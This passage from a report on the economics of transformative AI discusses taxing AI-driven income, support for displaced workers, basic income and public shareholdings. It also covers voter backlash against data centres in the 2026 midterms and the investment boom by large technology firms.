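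Korinek and Lockwood consider this a fatal weakness in a more distant future where AI systems act on their own and use most output to build more AI, leaving little human spending to tax. They compare the problem with harvesting a forest. People could take a share of the AI systems' capital each year and leave the rest to grow. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at about 4%. That result is little guide to policy today, but it explains why they recommend taxing chips and robots later rather than now.

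Higher taxes on capital could raise substantial sums sooner, but would deter some investment. How much they deter depends on whether they fall on normal returns or on rents, which are profits beyond what an investor needs to go ahead. Suppose a firm requires a return of 8% and expects 20% from a data centre. A tax of half the profit above 8% would leave it with 14%, so it would still build. If the firm expected a second project to return 9%, a 21% tax on all the profit would leave about 7%, and the firm would drop it. Ideally, governments would tax only rents, but they cannot easily tell a rent from a reward for taking a risk that happened to pay off.

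Barhoumi and colleagues report that higher corporate taxes would only partly replace lost labour taxes, because firms can shift profits abroad and countries compete to attract them. They favour taxing capital income when it reaches individuals, who move less easily than profits do. In the United States, Dynan and colleagues list options such as restoring the higher pre-2017 corporate and top income tax rates, and ending a rule that lets heirs avoid tax on gains made before the owner died. A federal wealth tax might be unconstitutional, though states could try one. Economists who support a proposed tax on California's billionaires estimate that those billionaires paid only 0.2% of their wealth a year in individual income tax from 2023 to 2025.

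Taxes aimed at AI have limited uses. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or writes, and AI firms charge by the token. In *Token Taxes*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a surcharge on each use at the point of sale. It would raise money in the country where people use AI, even if the data centre is abroad, and they argue that governments could enforce it by auditing AI providers. At present it would raise little. If customers spend $200 billion a year on AI services, a 10% tax brings in at most $20 billion, less than 0.1% of US GDP. Korinek and Lockwood would apply such a tax only to households, because taxing a business such as a law firm would discourage it from adopting tools that would make it more productive.

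In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, a review from September 2026, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka test these taxes as automation deepens, from an economy in which AI is a tool, to one in which it fully automates some essential tasks, to one in which it can do everything. They assume that governments share out the proceeds of each tax equally.

| Tax | Main weakness | Long-run effect on income inequality |
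|---|---|---|
| Capital, including chips and robots | investors may build less or move abroad | reduces it |
| Consumption | misses reinvested profits | reduces it less |
| Land and energy | natural resources earn under 5% of income today | reduces it less, and less certainly |
| Tokens | AI software may become very cheap | none |

The results, like the bottleneck argument, rest on the idea that income goes to whatever is scarce. While some essential tasks still need people, much of the income goes to workers. Once AI can do every task, the machines it runs on are scarce instead, so the owners of chips and robots receive nearly all the income. In either case, AI software becomes so plentiful that its share of income shrinks, and a tax on it raises less relative to GDP over time. The review finds that a token tax can still reduce inequality for a while.

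That finding assumes each input earns roughly what it contributes. A few AI developers might instead keep prices high for decades. A tax on their services or profits would then keep raising money. The model also leaves out how people and firms respond to each tax, so it gives the direction of the effects but not their size.

Growiec and colleagues also discuss a proposal from the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* for governments to cap the number of chips and robots that firms may build, auction the permits, and pay the revenue to citizens. They find that this works much like a tax on capital but is harder to evade, because firms pay before they build.

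### Help for people who lose their jobs

The simplest response to job losses is to extend unemployment insurance, because it already exists and nobody has to prove that AI was to blame. American states typically pay about half of a person's former wage, up to a limit, for 26 weeks. Somebody whose occupation has shrunk may need much longer to train for another. Paying benefits for longer helps, but people search less hard for work when their benefits are far from running out.

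Unemployment insurance stops when a person finds a job, even if the new job pays much less. Wage insurance covers part of that loss. Under a US programme for workers displaced by trade, people aged 50 and over could receive half the difference between their old and new pay for up to two years. A machinist who went from $60,000 to $40,000 would have received $10,000 a year. Congress let the programme lapse, and workers who lost their jobs after June 2022 are not eligible.

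Studies cited by Dynan and colleagues found that eligible workers were more likely to be employed afterwards and earned more in the short run, but about the same in the long run. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) estimates that the programme raised the chance of having a job by 8% to 17% and largely paid for itself. These results are good evidence for helping workers who have other jobs to go to, but they are much weaker evidence about an economy in which AI is taking over many occupations at once.

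Retraining has the same limitation. Some programmes that train people for particular industries with vacancies have raised their earnings for years, though government training overall has a mixed record. Participants in the IMF's exercise worried that workers would retrain for jobs that were also about to disappear.

Dynan and colleagues suggest that if there were permanently too few jobs, governments could subsidise employers, encourage earlier retirement or create jobs directly. They think caring for children and old people would suit public employment better than the building projects of the 1930s, because it needs less equipment and many people want care they cannot afford.

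### Cash or shares?

A universal basic income would pay everybody a regular sum, whether or not they worked. In the United States, $15,000 a year for each person would cost over $5 trillion, nearly as much as the federal government spends on everything except defence and interest. Whether growth from AI could fund this depends on how much the economy grows. Making a $30 trillion economy 35% larger, as in the fourth scenario, would add about $1.6 trillion of revenue a year at the 15% rate for capital income. That is less than a third of the cost, so the government would also need large tax rises or benefit cuts. Ten years of growth at 10% instead of 2% would add over $6 trillion of revenue a year, perhaps enough to cover the cost without either.

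By then, people might not think $15,000 was enough. Growiec and colleagues point out that a fixed payment becomes irrelevant in a fast-growing economy unless the law links it to total income or capital, and that owners of capital would have a reason to lobby against the link. They also call basic income on its own neutral for inequality because it adds the same amount to every income, which leaves the dollar gap between incomes unchanged but reduces the ratio. If one person's income is $20,000 and another's is $200,000, giving each $15,000 reduces the ratio from ten to about six.

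Governments could also make occasional cash payments, as Guyana has done with its oil money. These cost less than regular payments and are easier to stop, but people cannot plan around them.

The alternative is universal basic capital, under which everyone would own part of the country's firms and receive a share of their profits. Payments would rise with profits without any further vote. In Growiec and colleagues' comparison, this is the only policy that makes ownership itself more equal, and it works at every stage of automation. But they say people must not be able to sell their shares. Otherwise those who needed money would sell to those who had it, and ownership would become concentrated again.

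A government could hold the shares for everyone in a sovereign wealth fund. Owning a fifth of a firm is economically similar to taxing a fifth of its profits, but Dynan and colleagues see practical differences. A narrow majority in Congress can cut a tax rate, while selling off a public fund would meet more resistance. Firms also work hard to reduce the profits they report to tax authorities so they can pay their shareholders more, and the fund would be one of those shareholders.

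The fund first has to acquire the shares. Borrowing to buy them would lose the government money if they returned less than the interest, and this would happen just when a failed AI boom had also reduced its revenue. The government could instead require firms to pay a tax in new shares, but to tax only AI firms it would have to decide which firms those are. Many AI companies have stayed private while their value rose sharply, so a fund that bought only publicly traded shares might miss much of the gain.

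A small public fund that owned shares in AI companies would not change many lives. Suppose that AI companies are worth $10 trillion and the public owns 10% of them. A 5% return on that stake is $50 billion a year, or about $150 for each American. If the companies became ten times more valuable, the return would be about $1,500 each. Politicians would also have to decide whether the fund should use its shareholder votes to influence companies, since those votes could be used to serve the public or to reward the government's friends.

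Individual accounts reduce that risk by giving each person their own shares. If people can sell their shares freely, some will make poor decisions, and ownership will drift back to the rich. Banning sales would make the accounts more like a government fund held in individuals' names. AI Frontiers cites the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, who want governments to start experimenting now because spreading ownership widely would take decades.

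### Countries that buy AI from elsewhere

Almost all of these proposals assume that the government can claim a share of the profits. In December 2025, the IMF and the Economics of Transformative AI Initiative, a University of Virginia group, ran a scenario exercise that looked at what might happen in countries where it can't. Barhoumi and colleagues report that 45 to 50 people took part, about 30 of them IMF staff and the rest from universities, research organisations, the Federal Reserve and the AI developer Google DeepMind. They worked in six groups, first asking what would happen if policies stayed the same and then how governments would respond.

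Both scenarios assumed that AI would match human experts within about five years, a timetable taken from the heads of leading AI companies. They differed in how fast AI spread. In "baseline diffusion", regulation, public resistance and power shortages slowed adoption, and investors lost some enthusiasm in 2027. In "runaway diffusion", firms adopted AI almost everywhere with few obstacles, and many needed few employees or none.

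In both scenarios, participants expected output to rise and public finances to come under pressure. Revenue from wage taxes would fall as the need for support grew, most severely in the runaway case. Social insurance that depends on having had a job would work less well, so participants wanted safety nets that did not require a work history. They thought the loss of revenue would be worst in countries that mainly consume AI services.

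A country that runs call centres for American companies could lose tax revenue when those companies adopt AI. If the industry pays $1 billion in wages taxed at 20%, the government collects $200 million. When the American clients switch to AI, the wages and the tax revenue disappear, and the savings become profits in the United States. A token tax, charged on AI use, would not replace the lost revenue, because the clients use the AI in America. It would raise money only when the country's own firms and households bought AI services.

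Participants also expected robots to bring some manufacturing back to rich countries, closing a route by which poorer countries have developed. Capital might follow, moving to places with reliable electricity and strong institutions. Governments of countries that lost factories and investment would have less money for the power supply and training needed to catch up, and those already in debt could not easily borrow it. Barhoumi and colleagues call for international cooperation on taxes, but the countries where the profits arise would have to agree to share them.

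The exercise produced no estimates of how much revenue any country would lose, and its findings are informed guesses about what would happen if AI progressed very rapidly. A country could plausibly lose revenue this way even if progress were slower, since its firms can lose customers to foreign AI long before AI can do everything.

### Acting before the effects are clear

In October 2025, the AI developer Anthropic published *Preparing for AI's economic impact*, which listed ideas for further study. Eastgate Software, a technology company that summarised the list, says it included taxes on computing or tokens, help for displaced workers, value-added taxes, and public funds with stakes in AI firms. It also says Anthropic did not endorse any of these ideas.

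Anthropic went further in June 2026 with a framework that set out responses to three levels of unemployment: 5%, 10% and an unspecified "unprecedented" level. The rate was then 4.3%, according to Fortune (2026). At 10%, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* prioritizes expanded unemployment insurance and support for particular industries. At the unprecedented level, it calls for new sources of tax revenue and suggests basic income, sovereign wealth funds or shared equity. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a basic income might require a tax on "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains, according to Bloomberg Law.

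Anthropic and OpenAI both have an interest in this debate, and both were moving towards selling shares to the public when the framework appeared. A promise of compensation later could make people more willing to accept rapid automation now, and unemployment benefits funded by general taxation cost developers little. But a tax on AI companies would cost Anthropic money, which makes Amodei's support for one more credible. Anthropic's influence also extends slightly into the academic work. Korinek, who helped organise the IMF workshop, has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, though according to Brookings the company had no input into *Public finance in the age of AI*, his paper with Lockwood.

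A serious drawback of waiting for high unemployment is that many people could stop working without the unemployment rate rising much. In Dynan and colleagues' fourth scenario, all the extra income goes to capital and 6% fewer people work, but unemployment rises by only 2 percentage points, because most of the people affected stop looking for jobs and no longer count as unemployed. Starting from 4.3%, the rate would reach 6.3%, above Anthropic's first threshold but far below its second, so the new taxes and shared ownership might never come into force.

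Dynan and colleagues see the case for waiting, since a government that knows what AI has done can target its help better. But they note that much of the debate about Chinese imports came only after the damage to American towns was entrenched, and that owners who had grown rich from AI by then would be better able to block reform. In a shorter article, *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*, they suggest starting wage insurance, training and public purchases of shares on a small scale, so that governments could expand them quickly. Congress could also pass laws that take effect automatically. In one of their examples, the government would start buying shares once capital's share of national income passed a set level. That rule would work in the fourth scenario even if unemployment never reached 10%.

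## How would workers and voters react?

On 29 October 2026, the US government reported that the economy had grown at an annualised 3.4% over the summer. In the midterm elections five days later, President Trump's Republicans lost both houses of Congress, and voters approved nearly every local measure to restrict data centres. Prices had been rising faster than most people's pay. Voters could react the same way to a jump in growth from AI if the gains went to shareholders while everyone else saw their bills rise.

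### Why growth can be unpopular

Suppose AI raises the income of 60 households in a town by $1,000 a year and cuts the income of the other 40 by $1,000. The town's total income rises by $20,000 a year, but its residents may not be happier overall. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated in 1992 that people weigh a loss about 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain. At that rate the 40 losses outweigh the 60 gains, as they would at any weight above 1.5. The estimate came from students choosing between hypothetical gambles, so it is only a rough guide to how people vote.

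People who gain from AI may also give it no credit. In survey research published in 2024, the economist Stefanie Stantcheva found that employees tend to credit their own good work for a pay rise but blame governments and companies for higher prices. AI's drawbacks are also easier to see than its benefits. For example, a data centre's noise, water use and power lines affect the people who live near it, while its customers can live anywhere.

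### Pay and prices in 2026

The table compares US growth with what happened to pay. All the figures are after inflation.

| Measure | Change over a year |
|---|---|
| GDP | +2.3% |
| Output per hour | +2.1% |
| Average hourly compensation, including benefits | +1.0% |
| Average hourly pay | −0.5% |
| Median weekly pay of full-time workers | about −1.9% |

The compensation figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), which also puts labour's share of business output at 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The hourly pay figure, from the Bureau's *Real Earnings* (2026), leaves out benefits such as employers' pension contributions. The median is the middle worker's pay, so large rises at the top do not lift it. Median weekly earnings rose 1.5% while prices rose 3.5%, according to ANI's *US wage growth trails inflation as weekly earnings rise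 1.5% in Q3* (2026).

Richer households, whose shares had gained value, did most of the extra spending that drove growth, according to Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026). After inflation, total wages had risen only 0.6% in a year, too little to support that much extra spending, according to The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable*.

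Some of AI's costs reached ordinary households. Computer prices, which had fallen for decades, rose nearly 10% in the year to September, according to The Korea Times' *US inflation runs hotter than expected* (2026). Electricity prices had been rising for longer. The Washington Examiner's *Electricity prices rose in November against backdrop of surging energy demand* reports that they rose 6.9% in the year to November 2025, when overall inflation was 2.7%. An increase of that size adds about $10 to a monthly bill of $150.

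Petrol cost over 37% more in October 2026 than a year earlier, so a driver who used to spend $150 a month was paying about $55 extra. In *A Deeper Dive into Real Wage Trends*, the economics blogger econjared (2026) estimates that without the war with Iran, inflation would have been about 2.7% instead of 3.7% and real hourly wages would have risen slightly. On that estimate, AI was not the main reason pay fell behind prices in 2026.

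A modest jump in productivity growth would probably raise average pay, though the worker in the middle could still miss out. Average compensation rises about as fast as output per hour, minus any proportional fall in labour's share, assuming that consumer prices and the prices of what firms produce rise together. If output per hour grew 4% a year for ten years, average compensation would stand still only if labour's share fell from 53% to about 36%. That 32% fall in a decade would be much faster than the recent decline, which has been almost 20% since 2000, according to Fight Back! News' *Job market strengths and weaknesses in October 2026* (2026).

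### Has AI taken people's jobs?

The national figures show little sign of mass job losses. Unemployment was 4.1% in August, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), and employers added 165,000 jobs in October. New claims for unemployment benefits were at a 57-year low in November. But low layoffs do little to help people looking for a first job. Fight Back! News, an activist site, describes a market in which firms neither fire nor hire much, and reports that the number of people working part-time because they could not find full-time work rose by 339,000 in October.

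The best-known evidence of harm to workers concerns the young. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford studied the payroll records of millions of American workers. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then tracked employment by age group before and after generative AI spread. In the first version of the paper, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall.

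The comparison accounts for anything that affected a whole firm, such as a drop in sales, but it can't fully rule out other causes that particularly affected young programmers or customer service staff. For example, technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared.

Broader studies from 2025 found no general displacement. Martha Gimbel and colleagues, at the Yale Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution, compared how quickly the mix of American jobs had changed since ChatGPT's release with how quickly it changed when computers and the internet arrived. It was changing only slightly faster, and the change had begun before ChatGPT. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. They found that chatbots had made almost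 no difference to either, and they could rule out an average effect of more than a percent or two.

These findings are compatible with the Stanford result. If 1.5 million young Americans work in the most exposed occupations, a 13% fall would remove 195,000 jobs. That is about 0.1% of US employment, and little more than the economy added in October. The graduates and their parents would notice the loss, even though economists could miss it in the national totals.

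### What people tell pollsters

Americans were wary of AI well before disputes over data centres reached the ballot. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults, half said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Another 10% were more excited than concerned, and most of the rest felt both equally.

An earlier Pew survey, in August 2024, asked 5,410 adults about AI's effects over the next 20 years, and 64% expected it to lead to fewer jobs. Only 21% expected it to be good for the economy, compared with 69% of the 1,013 AI experts whom Pew also surveyed. A visible jump in growth would therefore surprise most people, and might change some people's minds about the economy without making them feel safer at work. On regulation, 58% of the public worried that the government would not go far enough, and 21% that it would go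 too far.

In spring 2025, Gallup asked some 3,100 adults about the pace of AI development. About 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible. The question linked the slowdown to safety, which few people oppose, and did not mention anything respondents might lose. The result is good evidence that people do not regard speed as a goal in itself, but it does not show how much income they would give up for a slower pace.

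Public opinion of AI was still negative in late 2026, when most voters in exit polls thought it was doing more harm than good (CBS News, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026).

### Does learning about automation change people's politics?

*No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), by the political scientist Baobao Zhang, reports three experiments in the United States that tested whether worries about AI lead people to want different policies. Zhang gave randomly chosen workers information about the past and possible future effects of automation on jobs, then compared their answers with those of workers who had not seen it. The information convinced people that automation threatened American jobs but did not measurably change their views on welfare, trade or immigration.

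In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), Zhang and Anil Menon told different groups in a sample of 2,440 Americans that transformative AI would arrive by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Even the 2026 forecast did little to increase support for retraining or a basic income.

Workers who worry about new technology may want to slow it down rather than be compensated for its effects. In Spain, Aina Gallego and colleagues found in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (2022) that these workers were no more likely than others to demand benefits, but preferred policies that would slow the technology down. They were a minority, as most of the Spanish workers thought technology had been good for their workplace.

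Having people read in a survey that AI may take jobs is a weak test of how they would react if it did. The participants still have their jobs when they answer, and nobody has run the experiment on a workforce that has just lost its jobs. Participants also aren't told that AI has made the economy grow quickly, so these studies can't show whether good news about growth would make people more tolerant of the disruption.

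### Opposition to data centres

Voters can oppose data centers more easily than chatbots, because a town can refuse a building permit. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said in Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that the buildings had come to represent fears about lost jobs as well as rising energy prices.

Rising electricity bills made data centres a national issue. In November 2025, Georgia's voters voted two Republicans off the state's utility commission. Customers' bills there had gone up six times in two years, according to AP's *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025), and the main power company wanted to spend $15 billion on new capacity, mostly for data centres. AP also lists other reasons for rising bills across the country, including the cost of modernising the grid and protecting it from extreme weather, though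 opponents of data centres often leave them out.

Texas went furthest. Greg Abbott, its Republican governor, had promised to make the state the "epicenter of AI development". On 3 August 2026 he told regulators to audit every data centre waiting to join the main Texas grid, and to approve no more connections until they had finished. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that developers had to disclose details including who owned each project, how much power and water it would use, and what it would do about noise.

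The grid operator, ERCOT, had received requests for 474 gigawatts of power, about 90% of it for data centres. The most Texas had ever used at once was 91 gigawatts, according to Casper (2026), in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*. Developers would never have built everything they requested power for, since many apply in several places and drop the sites they don't need, but ERCOT had to work out which requests were serious. Developers of most large projects had just put up a deposit of $50,000 per megawatt to enter ERCOT's first joint study of how much power each project could have, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). The deposit for a 500-megawatt data centre would have been $25 million, and ERCOT then postponed the study.

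The pause had large gaps. It did not order existing data centres to use less power. It may not have applied in about 50 counties outside ERCOT's area, or to sites that generated all their own electricity, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). A developer in a hurry could therefore build a gas plant next to its data centre, which would avoid straining the grid but still affect people living nearby. Abbott set no end date and no limit on how many projects could go ahead after the audit. *Data center audit lacks specifics* (Cobler, 2026) reported that policy watchers doubted the pause would do much to curb growth. The advocacy group Public Citizen later found that the state was still issuing some permits, and officials shut down the automatic system that was issuing them.

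### The November 2026 midterms

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other counts differ because they cover other dates or define the measures differently. Ballotpedia, an election reference site, found that voters favoured tighter limits in 46 of the 47 measures decided in all of 2026 (cited in Chen, *Election results 2026*, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of under a thousand people, where voters rejected extra reviews for some industrial projects.

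The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) counts only about six localities that banned construction outright, and no state held a statewide vote on a ban, so the headline is misleading. Many measures capped a site's power demand, often at 25 megawatts, which would still rule out most large AI data centres. Others imposed delays, some of 180 days. One of the strictest, in Kansas, placed a ten-year ban on data centres that used more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

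More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). In Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80% voted for restrictions. Across all the local votes, 77% of 265,967 ballots favoured limits, according to *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, by Slade, Stockton and colleagues. These voters are a tiny part of the national electorate, and places that organise a vote on data centres are likely to be angrier than average. But national polls found almost the same level of opposition. In an NBC News exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

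Several candidates who campaigned on the issue won. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him by 50% to 45.1%, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). In Texas, Gina Hinojosa dismissed Abbott's pause as "in name only", promised a real moratorium and defeated him. Slade and colleagues, writing for an advocacy outlet, count at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who had backed a national moratorium, but do not say how many candidates who backed one lost.

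Data centres probably didn't decide even the Ohio race. Nationally, Democrats improved on their 2024 margin by 13 points among women and 16 points among men, according to KJZZ's *See how Latinos, young voters and other demographic groups fueled Democrats' big* (2026). Trump won Ohio by 11 points in 2024, so a swing of that size would have put a typical Democrat two to five points ahead there without any effect from data centres. Brown won by 4.9 points.

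The exit polls also suggest that data centres mattered less to voters than prices did. In the NBC poll, 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. Those shares are high for an issue that hardly featured two years earlier, but in a separate AP survey of 100,000 voters, about nine in ten said the same of the cost of living. Voters could name as many major factors as they liked. Most Republicans who opposed a local data centre still voted Republican.

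### Three things the public might do

**Workers might accept AI in return for a share of the gains.** American dockworkers came close to this after their strike in 2024. They had demanded a total ban on automated cranes, gates and lorries, but settled for pay rises of about 62% over six years and protection against fully automated equipment. Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* recounts how Hollywood's screenwriters struck for nearly five months in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. Both groups had a union that could stop work and an employer to bargain with, unlike a call-centre worker whose employer has already switched to AI.

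For everyone else, the share would have to come through the government, and people would need to believe that it would last. Even then, money might not be enough. In an earlier CBS poll, more people thought a data centre would help local tax revenue than thought it would hurt it, yet most voters did not want one.

**Workers and voters might demand that AI slow down.** This reaction has the most direct evidence, from Gallup's question to the 40 local votes. It is most likely when people can see what they object to and can easily block it. Growth led by investment makes both easier, because it requires thousands of large buildings that need permits. The economist Tyler Cowen expects that once AI visibly changes daily life, opposition will grow among people who had prepared their children for a different world. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, has already called for a ban on self-driving cars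 and trucks to protect drivers' jobs.

Still, a vote against a data centre is only loosely a vote against AI. If a town refuses one, the developer may build it in the next county, and the town's residents can go on using chatbots. Slowing automation would require rules on what technology employers may use, and the 2026 ballot results don't measure support for such rules.

Workers hurt by automation may blame something else, such as trade or immigration. In *Misattributed blame?* (2022), the political scientist Nicole Wu found that Americans whose jobs were easiest to automate were more likely to oppose free trade and to want less immigration, after allowing for other explanations. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) found that western Europeans more exposed to industrial robots were more likely to support the radical right. Neither study shows that people consciously blamed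 foreigners for the effects of automation. But workers rarely see the robots in a rival's factory that made their own plant unprofitable, and they often hear politicians talk about trade and immigration.

The 2026 election went the other way, with voters punishing the party in power. In exit polls reported by CBS News (2026), most voters said that Trump's tariffs had hurt the economy and that his immigration enforcement had gone too far, and about two thirds blamed his policies for higher costs. A slow or patchy AI boom would probably lead to more votes against incumbents, since they are the easiest people to remove. A future government facing that anger could turn on AI companies or on foreigners. Foreigners would be the more tempting target while AI's role in people's troubles remained hard to see. If large employers announced that AI had replaced half their staff, it would be much harder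 to blame anyone else.

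## What would firms and investors do?

If a jump in growth convinced investors that AI was profitable, they would put more money into data centres, which many voters want to stop. Their investment could raise growth further, until a needed input ran short or returns disappointed them. Firms that only use AI would face less risk than these investors, because they can pay for it monthly and cancel.

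### How investment could feed on itself

Suppose insurers and retailers report that AI has cut their costs, and productivity statistics start to show the gains. These firms buy more AI services, and investors raise their estimates of what a new data centre will earn. Investors move capital from other uses into chips, power stations and data centres. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, use the extra computing power to train better models and serve more customers. Better models can do more tasks, so customers spend more and expected returns rise again.

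In 2026 investors spent heavily on AI without waiting for official growth figures to rise. A jump in those figures would probably matter most to lenders who want evidence first. It might also help weak projects borrow, since national figures don't show which data centres are worth building.

Each round of investment has to pay for itself. Suppose a firm spends $100 billion on chips and servers that will eventually be worthless. The table shows how much the equipment must earn each year, after electricity and other running costs, to repay the $100 billion and give investors the return they require.

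| Required return | Useful life of the equipment | Income needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 5 years | $25 billion |
| 11% | 5 years | $27 billion |
| 8% | 3 years | $39 billion |

Early obsolescence hurts an investment in chips far more than a higher cost of capital does. Fast progress in chips therefore makes new data centres more attractive but reduces the value of existing ones. Interest rates matter more for longer-lived assets. A rise in rates from 8% to 11% increases the income needed from a power station with a 20-year life by 23%, compared with 8% for the chips.

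### Shortages and falling prices

Lasting growth would push up real interest rates, and borrowing had already become expensive by late 2026. The yield on ten-year US government bonds reached 5.04%, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Stocks Are In Their Deepest Reset Yet*, which summarises a note by the Indian broker JM Financial. Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) attributes slower and more expensive building to borrowing costs and a shortage of power.

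Chips that sit idle without electricity still age, but they earn nothing. If the five-year chips in the table sat idle for their first year, they would need to earn about $33 billion in each of the remaining four years, instead of $25 billion a year over all five.

AI processors also need large amounts of fast memory, and three companies make nearly all of it. Revenue at one of them, SK Hynix, rose 328%, according to JM Financial. Higher prices probably account for much of that, since a new memory factory takes years to build. Construction workers are scarce too. The National Memo describes widespread reports of businesses unable to find them and notes that deportations have made the shortage worse.

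Falling prices for AI services would also slow investment by reducing what a finished data centre earns. If the price of an answer halves, a developer must sell twice as many to keep the same revenue. Cheap AI could ruin the companies that built it even while it helped the economy grow. Shares fell in July 2026 when the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released a cheaper model, Kimi K3. Warsh listed the future price of tokens among the Fed's open questions: customers might pay more and more for the best models, while prices for older ones fell to the cost of running them.

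### How much investment would make sense?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, has put this loop into a mathematical model, which it describes in *GATE* (2025). The model has three parts:

- **Computing power.** Investment buys chips and data centres, and also pays for research that makes hardware and algorithms more efficient.
- **Automation.** More computing power for training lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and more for running the models supplies more "digital workers" to do them.
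- **Production.** Digital workers, people, machines and natural resources together produce output, and some of the output goes back into AI.

In the GATE model, an imaginary planner decides how much the world consumes and invests, aiming for the highest consumption over time. Bottlenecks between tasks limit growth, but less than in Jones and Tonetti's work. GATE's default setting is equivalent to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, twice the value Jones and Tonetti prefer.

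Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the best level of AI investment for the model's planner in 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. The model's announcement, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), gives a figure nearer $20 trillion. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year. If AI could produce that much value by doing all their work, having it one year sooner would be worth up to $50 trillion, so spending half of that to speed it up would look worthwhile. Most of the spending comes before AI produces much, so the model implies that an investment boom would precede the productivity gains.

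Growth in the default run passes 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks and reaches 23% in 2027, a figure Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely to be right. They also tried more cautious assumptions, in which investors doubt how far automation can go, developers capture only part of the value of their research, and displaced workers never find other tasks. With all three changes, growth was 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks. The first two cut the initial investment to about 15% of world output, still far above anything investors have done.

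Potlogea and Ho aren't sure why the gap is so large. Investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes, or may know something that the model omits. Potlogea and Ho take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but it seems to be better evidence against the model. The model assumes that enough computing power will eventually automate any task, and that software can replace people without robots or other extra equipment.

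Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the paper, admired it but objected that GATE keeps the relationship between people and AI fixed however capable AI becomes. He also pointed out that developers ignore some of the potential harms of their work as well as some of the benefits, so it isn't obvious that they do too little research. The blog post *On Not Feeling the AGI* criticizes the model for leaving out regulatory, legal and social obstacles. Some AI researchers think GATE is too conservative, because AI might improve its own software without needing many more chips. Epoch AI does not treat the model's output as its own forecast.

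### Spending in late 2026

Four American companies do much of the building. The table shows their planned capital expenditure (capex), or spending on buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets. The plans come from Fitzgerald (2026), *Follow the CAPEX*. The last column shows free cash flow, the cash a business brings in minus its capex, from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times.

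| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October | Free cash flow, July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn | −$33.5bn |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | −$9.1bn |
| Microsoft | over $140bn (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170bn | +$18.6bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $135–145bn | −$2.1bn |
| Total | over $640bn | $720–740bn | about −$26bn |

In July, Microsoft had planned to spend $175 billion, but it later cut the figure because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. The others could no longer pay for their building out of current income. Alphabet planned to raise $85 billion by selling shares and Meta $95 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026).

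Investors became alarmed at the end of October, and the four companies lost about $900 billion of market value after reporting their results. More than half of the loss was at Alphabet, whose search business was slowing as people read AI summaries instead of clicking on links. According to JM Financial, by late November American chip shares had fallen 40% from their peak for the year and South Korea's main index had fallen 48.5%, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies had fallen only 8%.

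The companies kept building anyway. Alphabet and Amazon signalled that they would spend more in 2027, and analysts kept raising their profit forecasts for chipmakers, according to Mint's *AI stocks look cheap, but skeptics say it’s a mirage*. In its note, JM Financial projects that the four will spend $935 billion in 2027. Bank of America's figure for the large cloud companies is $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Share prices can fall in a day when investors lose confidence, but investment might not collapse until much later, because a half-finished data centre earns nothing and a company therefore has good reason to complete it.

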